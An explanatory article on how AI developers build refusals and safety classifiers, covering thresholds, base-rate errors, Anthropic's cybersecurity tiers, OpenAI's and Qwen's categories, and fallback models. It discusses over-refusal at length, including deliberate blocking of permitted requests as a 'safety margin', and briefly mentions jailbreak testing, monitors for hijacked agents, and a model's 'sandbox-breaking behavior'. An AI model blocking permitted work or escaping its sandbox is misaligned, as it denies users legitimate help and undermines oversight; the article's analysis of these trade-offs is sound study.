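# Refusal tiers, thresholds and safety margins in AI models

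## Refusals, safety classifiers and the two ways they fail

A refusal is a response in which an AI system declines to do all or part of what a user asked. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, build in refusals because some of what these models can do would help a person break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Most people who ask about these subjects have ordinary reasons, and any method of deciding which requests to refuse will sometimes block harmless ones and sometimes let dangerous ones through.

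The problem is old but became pressing in 2026. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had judged its new Mythos model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were adequate, and only a handful of organisations could use it. Less than three months later, it released a model of the same class to the public as Claude Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in its own assessments, the company found that Fable 5 outperformed human experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant uplift, meaning help beyond what that person could get from other available tools. Anthropic considered a public release acceptable because of a set of automated filters around the model. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026)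 describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model, with strong safeguards on the version that anyone can use.

A programmer might paste a few hundred lines of code into a chat and ask the model to find the security flaws. This is routine defensive work if the programmer maintains the code, but it may be the first step of a break-in if the code runs on somebody else's server. Anthropic uses nearly the same example to explain dual use, which means being useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. It wants defenders to scan their own code for flaws, but attackers can use the same ability to prepare an attack. The wording of the request may be identical in both cases, and the code rarely shows who is asking.

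### Where a request can stop

A refusal can come from the model itself. Developers train a model to decline dangerous requests, so if the programmer's question looks bad enough, the model writes a refusal. This training is not dependable, because a model generates text partly by chance and can refuse a request on one try and answer it fully on the next. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, put 647 harmful requests from three public test sets to Google's Gemma-4-31B, eight times each. The model complied at least once on 60 of them, or 9.3%.

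A safety classifier can also block a request or an answer. It is a separate and usually smaller AI system that scores the text for danger, and a fixed rule turns the score into a decision. A developer can retrain the classifier without changing the model that writes the answers, as Anthropic did when it changed Fable 5's safeguards in June and August 2026.

Programmers can easily confuse a model's refusal with a classifier's block, because Anthropic's programming interface labels both "refusal". *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) points developers to a second field, which names the category (such as "cyber") when a classifier did the blocking. A classifier can also block an answer partway through. This could happen if the model began by describing a flaw and then wrote code that exploits it.

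A classifier that reads only the programmer's request has to predict the model's answer, and one that reads only the answer lacks the context needed to interpret it. Anthropic's earlier system used one of each. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the request while the model is still writing. Human testers who tried to get past it found serious weaknesses 2.2 times less often per attempt, but it used about 50% more computing.

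Another method needs less computing because it uses the model's activations, the many intermediate numbers a language model computes to produce each word. A very small classifier called a probe scores them, which adds almost no computation because the model has already produced them. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues built runs a probe on all traffic and a larger classifier only where the probe's score is high. In a one-month trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million requests, that is 55,000 second checks and 500 blocks. The probe can be sensitive because its false alarms only use some extra computing, and users don't notice them.

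The programmer may also trigger a classifier with text that someone else wrote. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks on Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results. A classifier can therefore block a harmless question about a folder of code because of something in the folder.

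### Scores, thresholds and errors

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a probe for Reflection AI's Beam model that shows how a score leads to a block. The probe gives a score between 0 and 1 at every token, which is a word or a piece of one. In one harmful request that they trace, the score starts near zero and climbs as the request unfolds. The alert fires at the first token whose score exceeds the threshold, which is the score at which a classifier starts to block. Somebody has to choose the threshold, because the scores don't determine where it should be.

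The classifier can fail in two ways, wherever it sits. In a false positive, the system blocks an allowed request, such as the maintainer's request for help with their own code. In a false negative, the system answers a request it should have blocked, such as the intruder's request for the list of flaws. Three ratios describe how often these errors happen.

- Recall = harmful requests blocked ÷ all harmful requests
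- False positive rate = benign requests blocked ÷ all benign requests
- Precision = harmful requests blocked ÷ all requests blocked

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of AI monitors, reports a "miss rate", which is 1 minus recall, and calls the false positive rate the "false alarm rate". Recall is calculated only from harmful requests, and the false positive rate only from harmless ones. Precision is calculated from both, so it depends on what share of requests are harmful, which causes most of the problems described below.

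False negatives may occur because a classifier overlooks a harmful request or because a user defeats it with a jailbreak, an unusual way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. A classifier's recall on ordinary harmful requests is therefore a poor guide to its recall on jailbreaks. Anthropic acknowledges both kinds of failure in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and gives them as the reason for blocking some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin.

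Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on 1,000 harmful requests about attack techniques and 750 benign cybersecurity requests. At a higher threshold, it caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of the benign ones. At a lower one, it caught 78.7% and flagged 5.7%, which amounts to 111 more harmful requests caught and 28 more benign ones flagged.

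The same probe at the same looser setting flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 benign coding sessions, about a tenth of the rate on benign security questions. A false positive rate therefore depends on the users as well as the classifier. Our programmer, who asks about security flaws, is in a group with a higher rate.

### When almost nobody is dangerous

Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and its classifier has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The request counts are assumptions that keep the arithmetic simple. The false positive rate is realistic, because Cunningham and colleagues set several of their classifiers to block 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

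The classifier blocks 99% of the 10 harmful requests, or 9.9 on average, so it misses one harmful request in every ten million requests received. It also blocks 0.1% of the 999,990 benign requests, or almost exactly 1,000.

| | System blocks | System answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Benign requests | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |
| All requests | 1,009.9 | 998,990.1 | 1,000,000 |

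Precision is 9.9 ÷ 1,009.9, or 0.98%. About one block in a hundred is correct, even though the classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and allows 99.9% of innocent ones. Most people who hear those two percentages expect most blocks to be correct because they overlook how rare harmful requests are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

Perfect recall would raise the classifier's precision only from 0.98% to 0.99%. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would raise precision to 9%, and cutting it to a hundredth would raise it to about 50%. Precision depends just as much on how common harmful requests are. With the original classifier, about half of all blocks would be correct if one request in a thousand were harmful, and 99% would be correct if 8% of requests were harmful.

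Axelsson described the same problem in computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The paper's example is a small site that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, grouped into 100,000 events, two of which are real intrusions. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the site gets about 100 false alarms a day, so even if the detector catches both intrusions, only about 2% of its alarms are correct. Axelsson worried that the human operator would soon stop responding to alarms. An AI classifier that blocks automatically has no operator to ignore its false alarms, so it keeps blocking users' legitimate requests.

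Recent tests of AI monitors show the same effect with measured error rates. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) has an AUROC of 0.879, a measure of how well it ranks bad cases above good ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When attacks make up 2% of cases and the threshold is meant to catch 80% of them, the detector's precision is 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. When attacks make up 0.1% of cases, its estimated precision falls to 0.4%. Precision also depends on the kind of harmless case. At the 2% rate, it is 11.7% if the harmless cases are all plainly benign and 3.9% if they are all hard to classify. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes a higher base rate of 8% and still finds two models whose alerts are wrong more often than right.

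The probe's trade-off looks much worse when harmful requests are rare. On the test set, where more than half the requests were harmful, the looser of its two settings caught 111 more harmful requests and produced 28 more false positives. If the same settings screened a million requests, 10 of them harmful, and the benign ones resembled the benign security questions in the test, the looser setting would catch about one more harmful request and block about 37,000 more innocent ones.

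If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of requests at random, a user who makes 100 requests in a day has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of at least one false block. But false blocks cluster on certain subjects, so most people never see one and a programmer who works on security sees many.

How many false blocks are acceptable depends on how much harm a missed request could do. A hundred for each correct block would be too many for a filter against rude jokes, but may be justified when a miss could do great harm. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, because it thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

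### Complaints and catches

Almost all complaints are about wrongful refusals, because a maintainer who cannot get help with their own code has a reason to complain, while an intruder who got the list of flaws does not. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests among AI models says that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. His account is good evidence that the interventions put off some users, but it doesn't show how many attacks the classifiers stopped.

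In the worked example, the classifier has a recall of 99% and blocks about 1,010 requests in a million. If it stopped catching anything harmful but kept blocking innocent people at the same rate, it would still block 1,000, and nobody reading the complaints would notice the difference.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Anthropic first tested Fable 5.2, the classifiers intervened about 55% less often than they had on its predecessor, Fable 5.1. This fall could come from a classifier that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or from a higher threshold that lets more harm through. Anthropic says that the safeguards are as robust as before, but this is a claim about recall and needs a separate test of recall to support it.

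Over-refusal here means refusing or blocking a request that the developer's own policy allows. Some complaints are instead about the policy itself. For example, Fable's classifiers block penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to attack its own systems, because Anthropic's policy for Fable is to block it. A professional tester may well be right to object to that policy, but the block is not an over-refusal.

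Judging a safeguard only by how many harmful requests it catches is misleading, since a system that blocked everything would catch all 10. The catch rate can also overstate what a classifier adds when the model already refuses some harmful requests itself. Karne tested four classifiers that read the text of a request, each set to flag 1% of benign requests. They caught requests the model refuses anyway between 1.1 and 6.4 times as often as requests it answers. Suppose the model would refuse 8 of the 10 harmful requests unaided, and the classifier catches 7 of those 8 and 1 of the other 2. The classifier's recall is 80%, but it prevents only one harmful answer, because the model would have refused the other 7 requests it caught.

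It would therefore be wrong to multiply the two layers' miss rates as if they were independent. If the model lets through 10% of harmful requests and the classifier misses 10%, the pair lets through 1% only if the classifier does as well on the requests the model missed as on the rest, and in Karne's tests it did worse. Adding more classifiers helped little, because 15 of the 21 pairs Karne tried missed the same requests more often than chance would predict. Cunningham and colleagues got better results with a probe and a text classifier trained for one subject, weapons of mass destruction. The errors of these two were more independent than those of a pair of text classifiers, and together they stopped more attacks than either did alone. Karne used general-purpose monitors, which may account for the difference. Until someone has tested a new combination on the requests the model would actually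 answer, it is safer to assume that its layers' errors overlap.

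## How requests are sorted from benign to prohibited

Counting a classifier's false positives requires a written policy that says which requests are allowed. Anthropic published the cybersecurity part of its policy for Fable 5 in July 2026, when the model returned to general use. Anthropic trains its cyber classifiers to distinguish four tiers of requests, and the policy treats all requests within a tier alike.

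| Tier | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems; writing, improving or debugging malware | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
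| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Writing secure code; fixing flaws that somebody has already identified; reverse engineering malware | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

Malware is software built to do harm, and ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

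Requests about the same piece of code can fall into any of the four tiers, depending on what the programmer wants. Asking for help with a flaw that a colleague has already reported is benign. Asking Fable to look for unknown flaws is low-risk dual use if other tools could find them, and high-risk dual use if only Fable could. Asking for a working exploit is also high-risk, and asking for a program that uses the exploit to spread from computer to computer is prohibited.

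Anthropic doesn't consider requests in the low-risk tier highly concerning and expects to allow many of them, but it deliberately blocks a large fraction. Someone who wants to scan a public server therefore can't tell from the policy whether Fable 5 will help.

The tiers also leave out some activities that people might associate with hacking, such as fraud, cheating in games, getting past captchas and stealing from cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic doesn't regard some of these as harmful, but it has separate classifiers for others, which can still block a request that the tiers don't cover.

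### What separates the tiers

Anthropic gives its reasons tier by tier, and they come down to three considerations.

A request is prohibited mainly when the skill involved helps attackers far more than defenders. For example, criminals can make a business out of writing ransomware, but a company gains little from knowing how to write it. Anthropic also prohibits some activities because they are openly criminal or could contribute to very serious harm.

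Many other skills are useful to both attackers and defenders, and whether their use is legitimate depends on who uses them and with what authority. A penetration tester breaks into a network, gains extra privileges and moves from one machine to the next, just as an intruder would. Unlike the intruder, the tester has the network owner's permission, but that permission isn't visible to the model.

When deciding whether to let Fable find flaws, Anthropic also considers whether other widely available models can already find them. If they can, blocking Fable mostly hinders the people trying to fix the flaws, because attackers can use another model. If only Fable can find a flaw, a successful jailbreak would give attackers something new. Anthropic points out that security researchers and the US government have long held that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly does more good than harm.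 It doesn't extend this argument to exploits, and blocks Fable from generating them automatically.

These considerations require different kinds of information. Experts can decide in advance, and in writing, whether ransomware mainly helps attackers, but they can't know in advance whether someone asking about penetration testing has a contract to do it. Whether other models can find a particular flaw depends on which models are available at the time.

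### Hard cases

Reverse engineering malware means taking a harmful program apart to learn what it does. Anthropic treats this as benign but prohibits debugging malware, although both involve reading the same code closely. Reverse engineering helps defenders detect and remove the program, whereas debugging makes it work better. This distinction separates most requests cleanly, but it doesn't fit all defensive work. An analyst might need to repair a broken sample before it will run in a test environment, and Anthropic's wording would put that repair in the prohibited tier.

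Defence evasion, which means getting past antivirus software and other detection tools, is harder to classify. Companies hire testers to do it to check whether their detection works. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise both defence evasion and data exfiltration (moving data out of its owner's control), but prohibits them because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks. If the tier depended on authorisation, as it does for penetration testing, defence evasion would belong in the high-risk tier.

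Fable 5 blocks both high-risk and prohibited requests, so its users would currently notice no difference between the two tiers. But Anthropic presents its block on high-risk work as temporary, until it can control who gets access. It says only that it may add or remove items from the prohibited list. Professionals can therefore expect to get access eventually for high-risk work, but not for prohibited work.

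Whether a model allows a search for software flaws can depend on the type of file being searched. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and compile it into a binary, a file of machine instructions. Companies that sell software often release only the binary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor released in September, describes finding flaws in binaries as more commonly an offensive technique, since attackers often lack the source code. Fable 5.1 therefore blocks searches for flaws in binaries but allows them in source code.

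Under this rule, having the source code counts as rough evidence that a user is authorized to look for flaws in the software. That evidence is weak for open-source software, because anyone can download the code. The rule also blocks some defenders, such as a hospital that wants to check a commercial program but has only the binary. Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons to look for flaws in binaries, but still blocks them.

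In biology, helpful and dangerous work can involve the same physical steps. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Another example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

Anthropic sorts biology requests into harmful, dual-use and benign, without dividing dual use into high-risk and low-risk. Fable 5 blocks harmful and dual-use requests. After an update in August, the dual-use group still included virology, toxicology and molecular design. A student who asks how captopril lowers blood pressure should now get an answer, but a chemist who wants help isolating a toxin from venom should not get it, at least from Fable 5 itself.

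The considerations from cybersecurity explain why these cases are difficult. Making vaccines doesn't mainly help attackers, so that consideration gives no reason to block. Proof that the user is authorised would settle the matter, but the text of a request doesn't provide it. Anthropic expects sophisticated attackers to present dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The remaining consideration is uplift, which Anthropic judged to be significant for Fable 5, so a good medical purpose is not enough to get a dual-use request through.

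### When other models catch up

Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software, became public in December 2021. Anthropic uses it as an example in a proposed scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. A model that could find the flaw would have helped an attacker greatly in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it, but would give an attacker nothing now because every scanner detects it.

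By the same reasoning, a request can change tiers over time. A search that would have uncovered Log4Shell in 2021 was high-risk dual use by Anthropic's definition, but today it is low-risk at most. Even if Anthropic didn't change its policy, the high-risk tier would shrink whenever another developer released a better model.

The classifier is trained on examples labelled at a particular time, so it would keep blocking what was high-risk in July until Anthropic relabelled the examples and retrained it. In the meantime, some of its blocks would become false positives even though neither the classifier nor the wording of the policy had changed. Anyone who measures over-refusal against such a policy needs to know when the examples were labelled.

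Judging uplift from a request is also hard, much harder than telling source code from a binary. A maintainer who asks for the flaws in a file doesn't know whether the model will find a careless mistake or one that only a top expert would notice. A classifier that also reads the answer can identify the flaw the model found, but it still has to estimate whether other models would have found it.

Anthropic's own tests suggest that uplift can disappear quickly. In September, Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, to Claude Opus 5, a less powerful model that is publicly available. In one test, the models had to find a flaw in open-source software and start building an exploit for it. Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%, so the stronger model had no advantage.

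The results for exploits were different. When Anthropic gave the models known crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, with some of the browser's usual protections removed, Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 98.0% of trials and Opus 5 in 52.4%. These results fit a policy that allows searches for flaws but blocks exploits. They are weaker evidence about the very complex flaws that worried Anthropic in July, because the flaw-finding test used only parts of programs that testers already knew how to crash.

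A line based on uplift also depends on other companies' decisions. If several developers release models that can find obscure flaws, Anthropic's reasoning favours letting Fable find them too, even if Anthropic thinks those releases were reckless. A list of named activities doesn't depend on what other developers release, although it can become outdated as attackers and defenders change their methods.

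As a developer's own model improves, the line can move in the other direction. In its mid-2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argued that broad access to dual-use cyber capabilities was "currently a net positive" because models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves. It warned that this opportunity for defenders might narrow as offensive capabilities improved.

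By September the argument had weakened. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop new attacks on them without human direction along the way. In one test, Astra built a working exploit against a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI still released the model broadly, but updated its cyber policy and trained Astra to apply a stricter boundary to accounts that seem risky.

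### What other developers put in the middle

Developers mostly agree about the extremes but differ over the middle categories, and similar names can hide the differences. In its March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI divides risky cyber requests into low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions. Its biology tests use the labels severe, dual use and benign. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a family of publicly downloadable classifiers that use the labels safe, controversial and unsafe.

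| Scheme | Middle category | What belongs there | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber | High-risk dual use | Work that resembles an attack and is legitimate only with authority | Fable 5 blocks it |
| Anthropic, cyber | Low-risk dual use | Work that serves defence more than offence | Fable 5 allows many requests and blocks a large fraction |
| OpenAI, cyber | High-risk dual use | Complex exploitation, large-scale scanning or automated searches for flaws, without theft or destruction | OpenAI reserves the riskiest kinds for vetted users |
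| OpenAI, cyber | Low-risk dual use | Legitimate or educational work that somebody could misuse | OpenAI generally allows it |
| OpenAI, biology | Dual use | Work on dangerous agents that could serve research or weapons | OpenAI trains its models to withhold risky help |
| Qwen3Guard | Controversial | Content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application | Each operator decides |

Anthropic and OpenAI use the same two category names in cybersecurity but sort some activities differently. Anthropic lists credential theft under high-risk dual use, while OpenAI counts it as a harmful action when the target is somebody else's system. Anthropic places scanning public systems in its low-risk tier, while OpenAI considers large-scale scanning high-risk. Anthropic treats malware analysis as benign, at least when it consists of reverse engineering, but OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for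 programmers, includes it among techniques that can also enable harm. Comparing how often the two companies' models refuse "high-risk dual use" requests would therefore be misleading unless both models faced the same requests.

OpenAI gives more weight to how much of the work the model does by itself. For GPT-5.6, it allows a person to lead a search for flaws in code with the model's help. It prohibits long searches that could be dangerous if misused when the model runs them as an agent, without a person directing each step. OpenAI reasons that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of steps. On this view, a programmer poses little danger by asking about one file at a time but may pose a lot by setting the model to search a thousand projects overnight.

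OpenAI's defaults for dual-use requests are nearly opposite in cybersecurity and biology. Under its standard policy, Astra typically allows most dual-use cyber requests. In biology, OpenAI scores the model on how safely it responds to dual-use requests, and scores helpfulness only on benign ones. OpenAI's monitors also restrict help with tasks such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus, which a vaccine laboratory might need as much as an attacker would.

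| OpenAI's biology test (1 is best) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe requests: safe response | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual-use requests: safe response | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Benign requests: no over-refusal | 0.989 | 0.978 |

Astra became safer on severe and dual-use requests and slightly more likely to refuse benign ones. OpenAI's scores don't measure how much legitimate research it refused to help with, because all dual-use requests count towards the safety score. If Astra withheld more from a vaccine researcher who asked a dual-use question, its safety score would improve.

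OpenAI also has a more general document, the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. An earlier version used "prohibited" far more narrowly than Anthropic does. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, that version applied the term only to sexual content involving minors. It classed information hazards and sensitive personal data as "restricted", so the model could still transform user-supplied material, for instance by summarising it.

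That exception resembles Anthropic's use of uplift, since a summary usually gives users less new information than fresh instructions would. But a category's name is a poor guide to how firm its rule is. When OpenAI introduced the update, it said that no idea was off limits for discussion, but that the model should never provide detailed instructions for building a bomb. The model therefore had to refuse such requests every time, even though they were outside the "prohibited" category.

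Anthropic and OpenAI write rules for models they run themselves, while the Qwen Team releases Qwen3Guard as a classifier for other people to use under their own rules. The classifier's middle label, "controversial", is therefore for content that some of those rules might allow and others prohibit. An operator can choose a strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe, or a loose mode, which counts it as safe.

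The team identified controversial content by comparing two classifiers. It split its training data in half and trained both models on one half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples so that one leaned towards "unsafe" and the other towards "safe". Both models then labelled the other half, and the team marked the examples they disagreed on as controversial. It then swapped the halves and repeated the process. The label therefore means that an example's classification depends on the model's leaning, not that the content is moderately dangerous, so a nearly harmless crude joke could be labelled controversial.

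The choice of mode greatly affects test results. The Qwen Team uses F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. On requests from the Aegis test set, the largest Qwen3Guard model scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation test set, it scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The classifier is the same, so the reversal comes from where the makers of each test set put the boundary between safe and unsafe requests.

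The choice of mode also affects the comparison with rival classifiers. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives Qwen3Guard an average of 90.0 on seven sets of English requests, against 87.0 for PolyGuard, but it uses whichever mode scores higher on each set. With either mode fixed, the average is about 86, so Qwen3Guard leads on these tests only when the mode is chosen to match each set's labels.

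### Topics and people

Fable 5 will refuse the same request from an intruder and from a tester with a signed contract. This seems to be a basic fault in the tiers, which sort requests by topic even though the danger comes from who is asking and what they intend. Anthropic concedes this for its high-risk tier, saying that context separates legitimate work from harmful work.

Developers reply that the text of a request is poor evidence of intent, because anyone can claim to have permission. If a system relaxed its rules for everyone who mentioned a contract, attackers would mention one. Models aren't good at checking such claims either. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. To address this difficulty, OpenAI trained GPT-5 to consider how dangerous its answer would be instead of classifying the user's intent, so that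 it can answer in general terms and leave out harmful detail.

Developers also use information about the user from outside the request. OpenAI looks for patterns in account behaviour, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together, and can restrict or ban the account. Under its stricter boundary, Astra refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests it would normally allow. OpenAI applies tighter rules on some subjects to users it believes are under 18, and both companies offer looser safeguards to people they have vetted. In these arrangements, developers use the tier to determine how dangerous a topic is, then decide how much of that danger to accept based on what they know about the user.

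Under OpenAI's March 2026 rules for GPT-5.4, two customers could send the same high-risk cyber request and get different results because OpenAI could learn more about one of them. For most customers, OpenAI monitored use and acted afterwards against malicious users. But some customers use the model on terms under which OpenAI retains none of their data, which makes it much harder to investigate an account later. For these customers, OpenAI blocked individual high-risk cyber messages unless the user had joined its vetted programme.

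This answer to the objection is reasonable but incomplete. OpenAI calls enforcement against accounts a coarse tool and expects it to flag some valuable defensive work. Vetting doesn't remove the danger, because someone could take over a trusted account or use it for work outside the approved purpose. An honest tester who hasn't been vetted still gets the same refusal as an intruder.

OpenAI warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps into a harmful whole across several sessions or accounts. Better information about a single request wouldn't solve this problem. Anthropic saw something similar when Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards. The testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but they reported 11 possible breaches. Anthropic's review found that its policy permitted all 11, since one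 involved finding and patching a flaw and the other ten were defensive or educational requests. A classifier that sorted every request correctly would therefore have allowed them all.

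## What the system does with a flagged request

The classifier in the worked example flags about 1,000 innocent requests in every million, but how much those users lose depends on what the system does next. A maintainer who asks for the flaws in a file and gets a refusal loses the whole answer. If a weaker model answers instead, the maintainer loses only what the stronger model would have added. If the developer closes the account, the maintainer loses every later answer as well.

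The choice of response also affects how much protection a correct flag gives, because an attacker may still learn something from a partial answer or a weaker model. Developers want a response that causes little trouble for innocent users but still withholds what an attacker needs.

### Refusal

An outright refusal withholds the most. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it tested the model on hacking tasks in a mode that blocks flagged requests without offering an alternative, and the model made no progress. Nobody tried to evade the classifiers in these tests, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the block would work against determined attackers.

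A refusal gives an innocent user no help, but the user knows that the system has declined and so can rephrase the question, use another tool or complain to the developer.

### Safe completion

OpenAI's earlier models, such as o3, learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on how harmful a request looked. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains the weakness of this approach with a question about igniting fireworks, which might come from someone preparing a July 4th display or someone building explosives.

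Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, put the same question to o3 in two wordings. o3 answered with full calculations when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the language was slightly more suspicious. An attacker could therefore have got the full answer by using neutral words, and an honest user could have been refused for clumsy phrasing. If a model can only answer fully or refuse, its developer must either have it refuse whole subjects, such as virology, or accept that some full answers will be dangerous.

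OpenAI introduced an alternative called safe completion with GPT-5 in August 2025. This method trains the model to give as much help as the safety policy allows. When asked for figures about fireworks, GPT-5 withheld them but pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier.

To train the model, OpenAI first gives it the written policy for a subject along with a request, and records its reasoning and answer. Another model filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the model on the remaining examples, with the policy text removed from the request, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives.

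In the second stage, the model practises on requests and receives a reward for each response. One scoring model rates the response's helpfulness, *h*, and another rates its safety, *s*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A response can earn helpfulness points by doing the task or by offering useful alternatives. These invented scores show how the formula works:

| Response to a dual-use request | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
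|---|---|---|---|
| Full, dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance with alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| More detail, with a minor policy violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

Multiplying the scores means that a severely unsafe answer scores low however helpful it is. It also rewards safe answers that are more helpful than a bare refusal. But the last row shows that the formula doesn't impose a strict limit. A small violation can raise the combined score if it makes the answer much more helpful, so the outcome depends heavily on how much the safety model marks down borderline answers.

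OpenAI also changed the test in its policy on illicit behaviour from whether a user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing to whether the answer would make the wrongdoing materially easier. A model can now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example. It should still refuse a question the policy would otherwise allow if the user states a harmful intent, such as a plan to blow up a building.

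To test the method, Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The first pair differed only in safety training. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in design and general ability, so the first pair is better evidence about the method. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users four times, and an AI grader scored the answers.

In the controlled comparison, safe completion improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, average helpfulness rose by more than one point on a 1-to-4 scale. GPT-5's safety score was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

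GPT-5's remaining failures were also less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The helpfulness scores partly reflect how OpenAI defined helpfulness. The scale gives a bare refusal 1 point, but an answer that withholds the requested information and offers good alternatives, the kind the training rewards, can get 3. Human reviewers provide a more independent check, because they judged answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

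The reviewers were experienced at general knowledge work but weren't necessarily specialists in the subjects of the prompts. A safe completion that gives only a general answer may satisfy a curious reader but be almost as unhelpful as a refusal to a professional who needs one particular figure.

OpenAI still scores dual-use answers by their safety in its biology tests for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. This is consistent with safe completion, but it doesn't show that OpenAI trains the newer models with the same reward.

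### Fallback to a weaker model

On Fable, Anthropic usually sends a blocked request to a less capable model (a fallback). At launch, Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers. Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests in all these areas, and Anthropic told users each time. In August, Anthropic moved flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Pogorelec reports that for Fable 5.2, released in November, Opus 4.8 still answers blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers blocked biology ones.

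A fallback inconveniences innocent users much less than a refusal does if the weaker model can do the job. It also gives an attacker little beyond convenience, because anyone can use the Opus models directly and paste in a question that Fable refused.

The weaker model, Opus 4.8, has safeguards too. Anthropic's verification programme for security professionals used to loosen its cyber safeguards, which shows that they can block some of these professionals' work. So a penetration tester may get no useful answer from either model. In biology, Opus can explain a laboratory result but can't match Fable on advanced research. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its block on dual-use requests meant Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development.

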